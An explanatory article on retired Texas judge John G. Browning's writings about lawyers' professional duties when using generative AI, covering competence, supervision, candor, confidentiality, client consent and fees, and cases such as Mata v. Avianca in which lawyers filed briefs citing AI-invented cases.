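# John G. Browning on lawyers' professional duties when using generative AI

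## Who is John G. Browning, and which rules does he apply to AI?

John G. Browning is a retired Texas appellate judge who teaches law at Faulkner University in Montgomery, Alabama, and writes about technology and lawyers' professional conduct. Since 2023, much of his writing has been about generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or other content in reply to a prompt. Lawyers in many American courts have filed papers citing cases that such software invented. Browning argues that the profession's existing conduct rules already cover this, because a lawyer who files an invented case has breached duties that are much older than the software. In his Akron Law Review article *Let's Chat About ChatGPT*, Browning (2024) attributes the problem to "lawyers neglecting duties of competence and supervision".

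### Career and writings

Browning has more than 37 years' experience as a trial and appellate litigator, with cases in both Oklahoma and Texas, and he was once a justice of the state appeals court in Dallas, the Fifth District Court of Appeals. According to Faulkner University's *John Browning*, he joined its law school in 2021 and is Distinguished Jurist in Residence there. He now teaches full time, according to the 2026 biography in his *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*. The listing for his May 2026 conference talk, *Ethical Responsibility in Learning How to Use Technology and AI*, also names him as of counsel (a lawyer attached to a firm without being a partner) at the Cole Law Firm in McKinney, Texas.

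In 2023 he became the first chair of TRAIL, the State Bar of Texas's Taskforce for Responsible AI in the Law. The 2026 biography describes that post in the past tense. Faulkner University also lists him, without dates, as a past or present member of the Texas bar's Professional Ethics Committee, which publishes advisory opinions on the conduct rules. His articles give his own views rather than the positions of either body. TRAIL's recommendations, such as a compulsory hour of technology education, came from a group that included judges, academics and technology providers, and ethics committees reach their own conclusions.

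His first full treatment of the subject, *Real World Ethics in an Artificial Intelligence World*, appeared in the Northern Kentucky Law Review in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. As he noted, no state or national ethics body had yet published an opinion on lawyers' use of AI. To fill that gap, he went through the American Bar Association's Model Rules one at a time. He was writing about tools that sorted documents, reviewed contracts and predicted how a judge might rule, and he thought lawyers using AI too little might prove a bigger worry than lawyers trusting it too much.

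In September 2023 he reissued the article for the State Bar of Texas's Computer and Technology Section with a new preface. In *Let's Chat About ChatGPT*, Browning (2023) says he warned a technology law conference that lawyers would soon be in trouble over made-up cases, and the next day read about *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem national news. The preface refers to the sanctions hearing of 8 June 2023 as a future event, so he must have written it within about two weeks of the story breaking. It also adds a duty missing from the 2022 text, candor to the tribunal, which forbids lawyers from making false statements of fact or law to a court and requires them to correct any they have already made. Lawyers have far more occasion to mislead a judge when they use software that writes briefs than when they use software that sorts documents.

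Browning's 39-page article on generative AI, *Robot Lawyers Don't Have Disciplinary Hearings—Real Lawyers Do*, appeared in the Georgia State University Law Review on 19 June 2024. It describes six incidents of misuse, surveys how judges, law firms, insurers, taskforces and ethics bodies responded, and concludes that the profession needs education more than regulation. Its main list of endangered duties includes competence, confidentiality, supervision, candor and independent professional judgment. Bias, to which Browning gave a long section in 2022, is no longer on that list.

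The 2024 Akron article is, according to its subtitle, a practical guide to the risks. It can be confused with the September 2023 reissue and an April 2024 paper for a land-use law conference, Browning's *Let's Chat About ChatGPT* (2024), because all three share a main title. The most recent materials are from a 2026 session that Browning and Ray Brescia, an associate dean at Albany Law School, taught for a conference of the federal appeals court for the armed forces. Their slides, *Lawyers Behaving Badly in the Age of AI*, count down ten recent episodes. Their accompanying packet, *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, reprints ethics opinions from the ABA, Florida, Texas and New York City, two court rulings on chatbots and confidentiality, and *Robot Lawyers* itself. It also includes Browning's article on generative AI and appellate courts, *The Dawn of the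 "AI Judge"?*.

### How a tool comes to invent a case

The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, one of the opinions in that packet, describes text-producing AI tools as prediction tools. Developers train them on large amounts of text, and the tools then answer a prompt with statistically probable output. Predicting probable text does not involve checking whether it is true. A lawyer who asks for a precedent will get what looks like one, with party names, a volume and page number and perhaps a panel of judges, but the case may not exist. False output that a tool presents as fact is called a hallucination.

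How often this happens depends on the tool and the question. Stanford researchers put more than 200,000 legal questions to three general-purpose models of 2023 and found, as Browning reports, that the models hallucinated at least 75 per cent of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. He contrasted these models with tools built for lawyers and described several of those tools as avoiding the problem, which was too generous to legal tools as a class. A week after his article appeared, another Stanford study, which Opinion 512 cites, found that AI systems from leading legal research companies hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. Software makers have since replaced the systems tested in both studies, so neither figure is a good guide to how often a lawyer would encounter hallucinations today. Courts still receive filings with fabricated citations or quotations, though,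 and Browning and Brescia list several federal rulings on them from February and March 2026 alone.

### Model Rules, binding rules and ethics opinions

The American Bar Association cannot discipline anyone. Its Model Rules of Professional Conduct are a template that each state may adopt, ignore or modify, as Browning explains. A duty binds a state's lawyers only when the state's rule-making body, often its highest court, adopts it. In Texas, the state supreme court issues the Texas Disciplinary Rules by order, according to Legal Ethics Texas' *Navigating the Ethics Rules*. The court can reject amendments that the bar's members have approved. Members approved a package of amendments in an April 2024 referendum, according to State Bar of Texas' *Supreme Court of Texas issues order on 2024 rules referendum* (2024). In August, the court adopted most of the package but rejected three proposals,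 two of them by five votes to four.

Browning's 2022 discussion of biased AI rests on Model Rule 8.4(g), which makes it misconduct for a lawyer to engage in discrimination or harassment in conduct related to the practice of law. He counted more than 13 states that had rejected the rule, including Texas. He still tells lawyers in those states to watch for bias, because statutes on lending and hiring may apply to their clients. That advice is sensible, but it concerns other laws. The Model Rules are a template for states, and because Texas rejected Rule 8.4(g), a disciplinary case there could not rest on it.

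An ethics opinion is a bar committee's advisory view of how the conduct rules apply to a problem. ABA Opinion 512, of July 2024, interprets the ABA's Model Rules, which are a template for states, while Texas Opinion 705 interprets rules that bind Texas lawyers. Courts and disciplinary authorities may follow either opinion but are not required to.

The table gives the main duties that Browning applies to AI, with their numbers in both sets of rules.

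| Duty | ABA Model Rule | Texas Disciplinary Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| Communication with the client | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| Fees | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| Confidentiality | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| Independent judgment and advice | 2.1 | 2.01 |
| Candor to the tribunal | 3.3 | 3.03 |
| Supervision of other lawyers | 5.1 | 5.01 |
| Supervision of nonlawyer assistance | 5.3 | 5.03 |

The Texas column uses the rule numbers in force since 1 October 2024, when the Supreme Court of Texas' *Final Approval and Adoption of Amendments to Texas Disciplinary Rules* (2024) took effect. The order added new Rules 1.10 and 1.18 and moved some neighboring rules up by one number (withdrawal from a case went from 1.15 to 1.16), but every duty in the table kept its number. The order also completely rewrote Rule 5.01, so earlier Texas material on supervision may not match the current text.

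Browning seldom cites the rules in the Texas column. *To Chat GPT or Not to Chat GPT* (Browning, 2023), a set of slides for Texas lawyers, gives the Texas numbers for the rules on competence, supervision and independent judgment. The 2022 article and *Robot Lawyers* argue from the Model Rules and the duties that states share, and the 2026 slides quote Model Rule 1.1. These texts mention Texas mostly for events there: a Waco appeals court encountered citations to nonexistent cases in a criminal appeal, two judges issued early standing orders (general instructions to everyone filing papers in their courts), and the taskforce was set up.

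Using the Model Rules is reasonable for a national readership, and it poses little problem for a Texas reader as long as she looks up her own state's rule, since the wording can differ. Model Rule 1.1 requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for a matter. The Texas rules define competence as having the necessary knowledge, skill and training or "the ability to timely acquire" them, so the definition itself includes a lawyer who can learn what she needs in time. The official comments to the Model Rules allow much the same thing.

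### Technology competence

Much of Browning's argument depends on Comment 8 to Model Rule 1.1, which tells lawyers to keep up with changes in the law and its practice. In August 2012, the ABA's House of Delegates, on the recommendations of its Ethics 20/20 Commission, added that this includes "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". Browning writes that until then, competence for most lawyers meant following new cases and statutes in their field. The addition created what lawyers now call the duty of technology competence.

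States took it up over the following decade, most of them copying the ABA's language word for word. California became the 39th in 2021, and the total reached 40 in March 2022. Texas is one of them. Its Comment 8, which Haynes Boone's *ChatGPT Ethics* (2024) quotes, says each lawyer "should strive to become and remain proficient and competent" and repeats the ABA's phrase about technology. Alabama, where Browning teaches, took up the question later, and in 2023 he published *The Duty of Technological Competence and Alabama Lawyers – The Time for Adoption is Now*.

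A comment explains a rule but is not itself a rule. A disciplinary authority would charge a lawyer with breaking Rule 1.1, or its state counterpart, and cite Comment 8 to show what competence includes. Judges have also treated technology as part of competence. In a 2014 Delaware case, a lawyer who had failed to hand over electronic records told the court that he was not "computer literate". The court replied that Delaware's competence rule specifically covered technology. It imposed monetary sanctions and treated disputed facts as admitted against his client.

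Browning can apply Comment 8 to ChatGPT without an amendment because it refers to "relevant technology" rather than to any particular tool. That phrase clearly covers chatbots, but it is so broad that it doesn't specify how much a lawyer must know about a given tool or how far she must check its output.

### Discipline, sanctions and malpractice

A lawyer who files an invented case can face consequences from three directions, and Browning's examples move among them freely.

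The judge in the case imposes court sanctions. In federal court the usual basis is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for its legal and factual basis. The judge can fine the lawyer, strike the filing or order the lawyer to pay the other side's costs. Bar discipline concerns the lawyer's license. A state authority, often under the state's highest court, decides whether the lawyer broke the conduct rules and can censure, suspend or disbar the lawyer. A malpractice claim is a civil suit in which the client seeks compensation. The client must generally show that the lawyer's work fell below the professional standard of care and caused a loss. A breach of the conduct rules does not by itself prove malpractice.

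One filing can lead to both a court sanction and professional discipline. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined Amir Mostafavi $10,000 for a brief in which, by Browning and Brescia's count, 21 of 23 case citations were fabricated. In February 2026 the State Bar Court recommended a one-year suspension, which he had agreed to, after finding that he had "recklessly and with gross negligence" failed to perform competently.

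A court and the authority that controls a lawyer's license can differ on how serious the lawyer's conduct is. Browning describes the case of James Edward Oliver, an Oklahoma bankruptcy lawyer licensed since 1967 who could not master electronic filing. The bankruptcy judge suspended him twice and assigned him homework. When she learned that he had paid another lawyer to write it, she permanently barred him from her court. The Oklahoma Supreme Court, which controlled his license, only publicly censured him.

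Malpractice is the least settled of the three. In *Robot Lawyers*, Browning discusses the case of Pras Michel, a rapper who sought a new trial partly because his lawyer had used an AI tool to prepare the closing argument. Browning asks whether improper use of generative AI could breach the standard of care, but doesn't answer. Neither that article nor the 2022 one reports a malpractice judgment over generative AI. A ruling in the 2026 slides suggests how a claim might arise. On 5 February 2026, a federal judge in New York entered default judgment against a client whose lawyer, Steven Feldman, had repeatedly cited fake cases. The client lost the lawsuit because of the lawyer's conduct, and malpractice suits exist to recover that kind of loss.

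## What must a lawyer understand, supervise and check?

Steven Schwartz, who used ChatGPT to research a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, told the court that he was "unaware of the possibility that its content could be false". Browning calls this the "caveman lawyer defense" and rejects it. In his 2023 preface, he gives lawyers three choices when technology bears on a case: understand the technology and its limits before using it, have someone on the team who does, or turn down the engagement.

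### Competence

Browning wrote in 2022 that lawyers must know the basics of any tool they use, including what it can't do, but that technology competence does not require them to be programmers. He expects most lawyers to need an expert to judge whether a developer is reputable or a product is secure.

His second choice has judicial support. The Delaware court that rejected a lawyer's plea of computer illiteracy in 2014 also said that lawyers who cannot master the technology their practice requires should hire colleagues or consultants who can. Browning also cites a Florida case in which a law firm missed an appeal deadline because of a faulty e-mail system. The courts refused to excuse the firm, which had knowingly kept the system to save money, and the fee award against its client grew to more than $1 million.

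The third choice, declining the work, suits cases like these better than it suits chatbots. A litigator cannot avoid e-mail or electronic evidence, so one who can't handle them has to find help or decline the work. But a lawyer doesn't need ChatGPT to oppose a motion to dismiss, so one who doesn't understand it can research the point another way, at least until a court or ethics body holds that competent practice requires AI.

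Browning also argues that Schwartz should have known better, because ChatGPT's weaknesses were "hardly a secret". His first example is a warning that the New Zealand Law Society gave its members in March 2023. Schwartz's firm filed the brief on 1 March, so the warning is very unlikely to have reached him in time. The argument is much stronger three years later. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that if ignorance of the risks was ever an excuse for filing unchecked AI text, it no longer is.

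### Supervision

Browning applies Model Rule 5.3, on nonlawyer help, to software because the wording of the rule's title changed from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance". He takes the new word to include all help, "human or not".

Browning dates the change to 2017, but it appears to come from the ABA's amendments of August 2012, which also added technology to Comment 8. Those amendments were written with outside services in mind, such as document companies and online storage. The body of Rule 5.3 still refers to a nonlawyer and "the person's conduct", so the text supports his reading less than the title suggests. According to Browning, the Florida Bar's proposed opinion of November 2023 reached much the same result by analogy, telling lawyers to review a generative AI tool's work as they would a paralegal's.

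Browning wants a supervising lawyer to learn what the firm's tools can do, to know enough to ask the right questions about them, and to review the finished work as she would a junior lawyer's. The duty to supervise therefore overlaps with the duty of competence, since she cannot supervise the use of a tool without knowing its typical errors.

### Candor

The candor rules forbid a lawyer from *knowingly* making a false statement to a court. A lawyer who believes an invented case is real has been careless, but she may not yet have breached those rules. Once the other side or the judge reports that nobody can find the case, she must check and correct the filing, or else stand behind a statement she has good reason to doubt. On the State Bar of Texas Podcast (2024), Browning described this duty as "being upfront with the judge" once the lawyer has been caught.

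A year later Browning represented a lawyer in that position, Heidi Hafer, at a hearing before his former court, the Texas Court of Appeals in Dallas. Hafer had filed a brief citing four nonexistent cases and did not correct it after her opponent's brief pointed them out. In *Rochon-Eidsvig v. JGB Collateral* (2025), the court found that she had not meant to deceive anyone but had still violated "basic duties of competence and candor". It ordered her to pay $2,500 toward the other side's legal fees and to take eight hours of courses on ethics and technology.

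### Mata v. Avianca, duty by duty

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. His lawyers needed authority for the view that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit.

Schwartz was poorly placed to research the federal law in *Mata v. Avianca*. Judge Castel (2023) found that he had always practiced in state court and that his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and he took it for a "super search engine". He first told it to argue that the bankruptcy paused the deadline, and later asked for cases that held this. ChatGPT produced them, in excerpts. Schwartz understood neither the area of law nor the tool, and either of Browning's first two choices would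 have helped him.

The supervision failure is harder to fit to a rule. Schwartz was not admitted to that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years. Browning finds a lapse in supervision "regardless of who should have been supervising whom". But Rule 5.1 applies to a lawyer with authority over another, and neither man clearly had it. Rule 11 applies more directly to LoDuca because he signed the brief. Castel held that signing without any inquiry was an act of bad faith, and he made the firm jointly liable.

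LoDuca and Schwartz repeatedly failed to be candid with the court over the next three months. On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. In April Judge Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then filed excerpts of the invented decisions. The filing did not mention that Schwartz had looked for the full text of one of them, *Varghese*, and failed to find it. On 25 May Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT, but said it had only supplemented his research, when it was the sole source of his arguments. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if LoDuca and Schwartz had come clean after Avianca's brief or his April orders.

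The ruling supports Browning's account of the duty of candor better than his account of the duty of competence. Because Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, he had to find bad faith, and he said that sloppy research alone would not have amounted to it. He quoted New York's candor rule but did not discuss the rules on competence or supervision, which Browning himself applies to the case. On Castel's reasoning, Schwartz might even have avoided a sanction if he had promptly and honestly confessed his ignorance.

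Browning also overstates the penalty, which he called "rather light". In *Robot Lawyers* he writes that the judge fined each lawyer $5,000, ordered them to take courses on technology and AI, and made them write apologies to the judges whose names ChatGPT had used. Castel imposed a single penalty of $5,000, which the two lawyers and their firm owed jointly. He ordered no courses, because the firm had already arranged training and more would be "redundant". The lawyers had to send the ruling to their client and to the judges, but Castel declined to require an apology because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology".

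### Five other early cases

*Robot Lawyers* lists the other incidents together, but they are not all alike. In two of them, a lawyer failed to correct invented cases after having reason to doubt them.

In *Ex parte Lee*, a Texas defendant wanted his $400,000 bail reduced. Chief Justice Gray (2023) held that his lawyer's brief was too poor to permit review, so the defendant lost his chance to have the appeals court consider his bail. According to a summary by the Texas prosecutors' association, TDCAA (2023), the brief cited three published cases that do not exist, and two of the citations led to unrelated Missouri decisions. The court inferred that the lawyer had used AI but did not report him to the state bar. Browning omits a fact relevant to candor, reported in 600 Camp's legal blog post *ChatGPT Strikes Again* (2023), that the lawyer had not responded when the other side pointed out the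 problem.

Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer two years out of law school, used ChatGPT for the first motion of its kind that he had drafted alone. On the day of the hearing, he discovered that the citations were worthless but did not tell the judge. When the judge raised the matter, he blamed an intern. He confessed six days later. Browning reports that Crabill was suspended for a year and a day. According to Law Week Colorado's *Court Opinions*, he had to serve only 90 days if he completed two years' probation.

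Browning calls the episode "a failure of character" rather than of technology. That fairly describes Crabill's lie about the intern, but it explains less convincingly why the motion was so bad. Crabill said he had "no idea who to turn to", and Browning himself goes on to fault the lawyers who should have supervised him.

He makes the same criticism of Dennis Block's Los Angeles law firm, which filed an eviction brief containing fictitious cases. A tenant's lawyer did not recognize the cases. The firm blamed a first-year lawyer who had relied on "online research" and had since left. The judge fined Block $999. AI probably wrote the brief, but this is an inference.

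In Michael Cohen's case, the client supplied the false citations. Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, wanted an early end to his supervised release after prison. He got three cases from Google Bard, not realizing that it could invent them, and passed them to his attorney, David Schwartz (not the Schwartz in *Mata*), who filed them unchecked. Another of Cohen's lawyers, Danya Perry, could not find the cases and told the court, as the duty of candor requires. *Robot Lawyers* does not cover the outcome. In March 2024 Judge Jesse Furman sanctioned neither Cohen nor Schwartz, because he found that Schwartz had been careless but had not acted in bad faith. He also refused to end Cohen's supervision.

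The failures alleged in the Pras Michel case were of professional judgment, not invented precedents, so a citation check would not have caught them. A jury convicted Michel in 2023 of offenses that included illegal campaign contributions. His new lawyers said that the AI tool used for the closing argument was experimental, and that the argument attributed another artist's song to his group, the Fugees, and missed weaknesses in the government's case. They also alleged that the trial lawyer had a financial stake in the tool's maker, which the company denied. Michel's request for a new trial was pending when Browning wrote. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly denied it in August 2024 because she was not persuaded that the lawyer's errors had caused a miscarriage of justice, and in November 2025 she sentenced Michel to 14 years in prison.

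### Three cases from 2026

Most of the recent cases that Browning and Brescia chose for their slides involve lawyers who had ample warning. In *Cartagena v. Dixon*, a New York lawyer named Blackburn blamed false citations on Lexis+ AI, a legal research product. Its maker, LexisNexis, told the court that he had never had a subscription. Two other courts had already sanctioned him over hallucinated cases, and this one publicly admonished him.

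*Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* raises the problem of supervision in a government office. A federal government lawyer in North Carolina filed a response with fabricated quotations, then asked to replace it with a "finalized" version that also contained fabricated quotations. The judge scheduled a hearing on whether the entire US Attorney's office should be held responsible.

*Fletcher* shows how the errors have changed. Heather Hersh's reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. She told the court she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the free databases she named, found none of the quotations there, and concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief. They fined her $2,500, partly because she had not been forthcoming. Elrod observed that false quotations from real cases are now a common error,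 and they are harder to spot than fake cases.

### How much review is enough?

Browning's answers differ on how much of AI's work lawyers must check. In 2022 he told lawyers to double-check AI work but added that "duplicating the entire task defeats the purpose". He said the reviewer should make sure that the product is "organized, relevant, and complete". That list omits accuracy, although he asks for accurate work elsewhere in the same article. In *Robot Lawyers* he writes that lawyers should verify "any information from a generative AI source", but he also predicts that expecting them to verify every output may become unreasonable as AI becomes part of ordinary software.

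Checking the result without repeating the search removes much of the conflict. Finding 20 useful cases in a database can take a lawyer days, while opening 20 that a tool has suggested takes far less time, and she would have had to read them anyway. In *Noland*, a case from the 2026 slides, the California court called it a "fundamental duty" to read the authorities cited in a filing and determine that they support the point, according to a TDCAA summary (2025). The Texas Court of Appeals in Dallas set the same minimum. Under *Fletcher*, the lawyer must also check quotations and facts about the case, since confirming that Hersh's cases existed would have caught almost none of her errors.

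Opening a cited case is a more reliable check than looking for signs that it is fake. Browning says one of the "glaring signs" that *Varghese* was invented is that its Eleventh Circuit panel included Judge Patrick Higginbotham of the Fifth Circuit. But Elrod, who sits with Higginbotham, notes that he occasionally hears cases in the Eleventh Circuit.

These cases also show a weakness in comparing generative AI to a junior lawyer. A partner can ask a junior where a case came from and expect a truthful answer, and after some years she may have good reason to trust the junior's work. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He needed an independent source because asking the tool about its own citation could not verify it.

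Even a full check of the draft's citations will not reveal a leading case or a better argument that the tool omitted. To find those, the lawyer must already know the field or do her own research, so the amount of review needed depends partly on how much she knew at the start.

### Is a first draft safe?

Browning and Judge Roy Ferguson disagreed about this on the State Bar of Texas Podcast in June 2024. Ferguson presided over a five-county trial court in west Texas and served on the taskforce that Browning chaired. Browning called generative AI "a great first draft", comparable to a memo from a very junior lawyer, and said lawyers could use it for motions and briefs. He said it gets a lawyer past the blank page, but someone more experienced then needs to review the draft.

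Ferguson was content to use AI for e-mails, internal documents and summaries of transcripts. He did not trust it to write even the first draft of anything that a lawyer would file or offer as evidence. About six weeks earlier, he and others had asked five major AI tools for a short brief on a yes-or-no legal question, telling them to argue the side that the law does not allow. Four of the five wrote eloquent briefs with invented law, including cases and rules. The fifth replied that it could find no viable argument and suggested calling a lawyer.

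That was one question put to five tools, and Ferguson called the results "a little dated" after six weeks, so they are weak evidence of how often current tools invent law. The design is still instructive because Schwartz did much the same thing in *Mata* when he told ChatGPT which side to argue and then asked for supporting cases. A lawyer with a weak position has the most reason to ask for help this way, and she should be most suspicious when the tool finds exactly what she wanted.

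In his other experiment, Ferguson asked AI tools to give finished legal text a friendlier tone, and they replaced terms that carry a precise legal meaning. "Substantially related", for example, became "connected to". Such edits could change the argument while leaving every citation correct, a problem that Browning's advice does not address. A lawyer who uses AI to polish her own draft therefore needs to compare the two versions word by word.

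Browning's position is narrower than the phrase "first draft" suggests. Weiner (2024) reports in *Akron Law Review symposium tackles AI and the law* that Browning told lawyers at the symposium that spring not to use public generative AI for legal research. On the podcast, his example of good editing was a lawyer who notices that the draft omits the leading case and adds it. She can do that only if she already knows the case. An AI draft may well save her time. Crabill, who was working alone on an unfamiliar motion, was the kind of lawyer most likely to want such a draft, but he could not have corrected it in that way.

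## What may a lawyer share with an AI tool, and what may the client be charged?

A lawyer who wants an AI tool to draft a settlement letter must tell it something about the dispute. Model Rule 1.6 requires her to keep all information relating to the representation confidential, whatever its source, and to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access to it. In his 2023 preface, Browning cited Samsung employees who had put secret source code and meeting notes into ChatGPT. He warned that a lawyer who does the same with a client's secrets loses control of them.

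### Confidentiality

Browning's 2022 advice on AI and confidentiality drew on roughly 30 state ethics opinions about cloud storage, where a lawyer keeps client files on another company's computers. He recommended that a lawyer learn in general terms how the tool works, read the contract or terms of service, find out what security the provider has, decide whether to add protection such as encryption, watch for security breaches at the provider, and teach her staff and her client what precautions to take.

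Browning also listed questions for the vendor: who there can see the data, whether the vendor shares the data with others, whether it would have to tell the lawyer about a subpoena, and what happens to the data if the vendor goes bankrupt or another company buys it. He concluded that a lawyer who is not confident that the client's information will be secure should not use AI tools in the representation.

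The analogy to cloud storage has lasted well. The Florida, ABA and Texas committees all drew on cloud-storage opinions when they considered generative AI, and the four precautions in Texas Opinion 705 closely match four of Browning's six. But a storage service that works as intended returns a file only to people entitled to it. Some generative AI tools are "self-learning," meaning that they add what users type to their data and may reproduce it in an answer to someone else, even without a security breach.

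Browning advised reading the terms of service, which might disclose whether the vendor trains its product on what lawyers enter, but he did not suggest asking about this. In its November 2023 guidance, California's committee tells lawyers to ensure that the provider does not use confidential information "to train or improve its product", a passage that the New York City Bar's ethics committee quotes.

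Self-learning tools can also leak information within a firm. The ABA committee warned in Opinion 512 that a tool used by only one firm could pass a client's information to a lawyer working for another client, or to one whom the firm must keep away from the file because of a conflict of interest. Asking Browning's questions about who has access would not uncover this risk, because they concern the vendor's staff and other outsiders.

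### When must the client consent?

Model Rule 1.4 tells lawyers to "reasonably consult with the client" about how they will pursue the client's goals. Browning takes this to mean that a lawyer must discuss any plan to use AI, explain the tool's benefits, limits and risks, and obtain the client's approval. He gives the example of a lawyer who might pay for software that predicts how the judge will rule in a patent case on which a company's future depends. In *Robot Lawyers*, he applied the same view to generative AI, writing that lawyers should make sure clients know about and consent to its use.

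The rule better supports requiring a lawyer to discuss the tool with the client than requiring the client's consent, since a lawyer can consult a client about a method without needing permission to use it. In Opinion 512, the ABA committee took a narrower view, requiring informed consent before a lawyer enters information relating to the representation into a self-learning tool. The lawyer must explain why she wants to use the tool, what kinds of information it will disclose, how others might use that information against the client, and how the tool would help. A standard paragraph in an engagement letter is not enough to obtain this consent.

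A lawyer does not need the client's consent under the confidentiality rule if she enters no client information, for example when she only wants ideas. She may still have to tell the client about the tool. The ABA committee requires disclosure when the client asks, when AI affects the reasonableness of the fee, or when the output will influence a significant decision, such as jury selection. It would probably also require disclosure if a lawyer used AI to predict the judge's ruling in Browning's patent case. For more routine work, Browning would require the client's consent, while the ABA committee often would not require even disclosure.

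State guidance on client consent and disclosure varies. In Opinion 24-1, the Florida Bar recommends getting informed consent before a lawyer discloses confidential information to an outside company's AI program, but does not require consent if no outsider receives the information. Browning quoted the proposed text of November 2023, and the final opinion of 19 January 2024 kept the passages he quoted on consent and fees. According to the Texas committee, California recommends telling clients that the lawyer will use generative AI.

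In Opinion 705, which it wrote at TRAIL's request, the Texas committee first considers whether the tool is safe. If a lawyer is reasonably confident that the tool will protect confidential information, the Texas rules may let her use it as she would use a copying service, though she should consider telling the client about the risks. Otherwise, she should not enter confidential information without consulting the client and getting consent.

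Browning's rule is simple, but taken literally, it would require a lawyer to get permission before running a grammar check. The New York City committee exempts AI features that lawyers routinely use in word processors and research databases, and Browning makes much the same point when he objects to judges' disclosure orders. He is also stricter than the ABA and Texas committees about insecure tools. They let an informed client accept the risk, while he mentions no such exception. His advice is a cautious office policy that goes beyond what these committees require. His main articles predate Opinion 512. He now teaches from it, but that does not necessarily mean he accepts its narrower view of consent.

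### Can an opponent demand the chats?

The conduct rules limit what a lawyer may reveal, while attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine determine whether an opponent can obtain exchanges with a chatbot. The privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer made to seek or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation. Browning and Brescia teach two February 2026 rulings on these protections and describe the rulings as conflicting.

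Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He used the chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defense, although his lawyers had not told him to, and the FBI seized about 31 of these documents from his home. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered them. Privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not expect confidentiality, since the privacy policy of Claude's maker, Anthropic, allowed the company to train on users' exchanges and disclose them to third parties. Work-product protection did not apply because his lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the reports, which did not reflect their strategy. Rakoff added that Heppner had waived privilege over anything his lawyers had told him that he then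 typed into Claude. The result might have been different if his lawyers had directed him to use Claude.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Sohyon Warner was representing herself, and the companies she had sued demanded records of her use of AI. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti rejected the demand as late and irrelevant, and also held that the work-product doctrine protected the records. He wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons", and found that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection because a waiver requires disclosure to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one.

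The conflict is narrower than it first appears. As Patti noted, telling a third party usually destroys attorney-client privilege but does not by itself waive work-product protection. Browning and Brescia also point out that Warner had no lawyer, so the thinking that needed protection was her own. Still, the judges disagree on whether typing something into a chatbot counts as telling a third party. According to Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus*, another federal court took Warner's side on work product in *Morgan v. V2X*. Crowell & Moring's *Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) lists *Morgan* as a Colorado ruling of 30 March.

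These rulings qualify Browning's 2023 statement that information entered into ChatGPT "loses its status as confidential information". Rakoff's reasoning supports Browning on privilege, but Patti's shows that another protection can survive. Neither Heppner nor Warner was a lawyer using AI for a client, so the question remains open for lawyers who do. Lawyers have good reason to warn clients against pasting legal advice into a consumer chatbot. The New York City committee recommends a similar warning for clients who use their own AI tools to record calls with their lawyers.

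### Could refusing to use AI make a bill unreasonable?

Browning sees two ways AI can raise problems under Model Rule 1.5, which forbids unreasonable fees and expenses. A lawyer who wants to use a costly AI tool must tell the client about the expense and what it might save later. A lawyer who refuses to use AI may bill for hours the work no longer needs, and Browning wrote in 2022 that this could also violate the rule in some circumstances.

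The two court decisions Browning relies on both came from Ontario in 2018. By his account, Kristen Cass slipped and fell at a bar, sued the company that ran it and lost, then objected to the legal costs she had to pay. Judge Whitten found the charges for legal research excessive, wrote that AI would "no doubt" have significantly reduced the lawyers' preparation time, and cut the amount. In *Drummond v. Cadillac Fairview*, the losing company objected to paying for the winner's Westlaw research, which it considered ordinary overhead. The court allowed the charge, called computer-assisted research "a necessity for the contemporary practice of law", and said that further advances in AI should be encouraged.

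The two Ontario cases do not establish a duty to use AI, although Browning concluded that such a duty had "already become reality" in Canada and that American courts would follow in time. Losing parties in Ontario normally pay part of the winner's legal costs, and both judges were deciding what one side could fairly collect from the other, not whether a lawyer had broken a conduct rule or what a client owed her own lawyer. In Browning's account, Whitten did not name an AI tool or estimate how many hours it would have saved. *Drummond* concerned a research database, and the court approved a charge for using technology but did not penalize anyone for avoiding it.

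American judges make comparable decisions when a statute or contract entitles the winner to legal fees, and they can refuse to award fees for excessive hours. *Cass* might help a party arguing for such a reduction, but a reduced award does not establish a professional duty. In Opinion 512, the ABA committee cites an American case from 2009 in which a Florida appeals court, also referring to databases, observed that lawyers had "become expected to use computer-assisted legal research".

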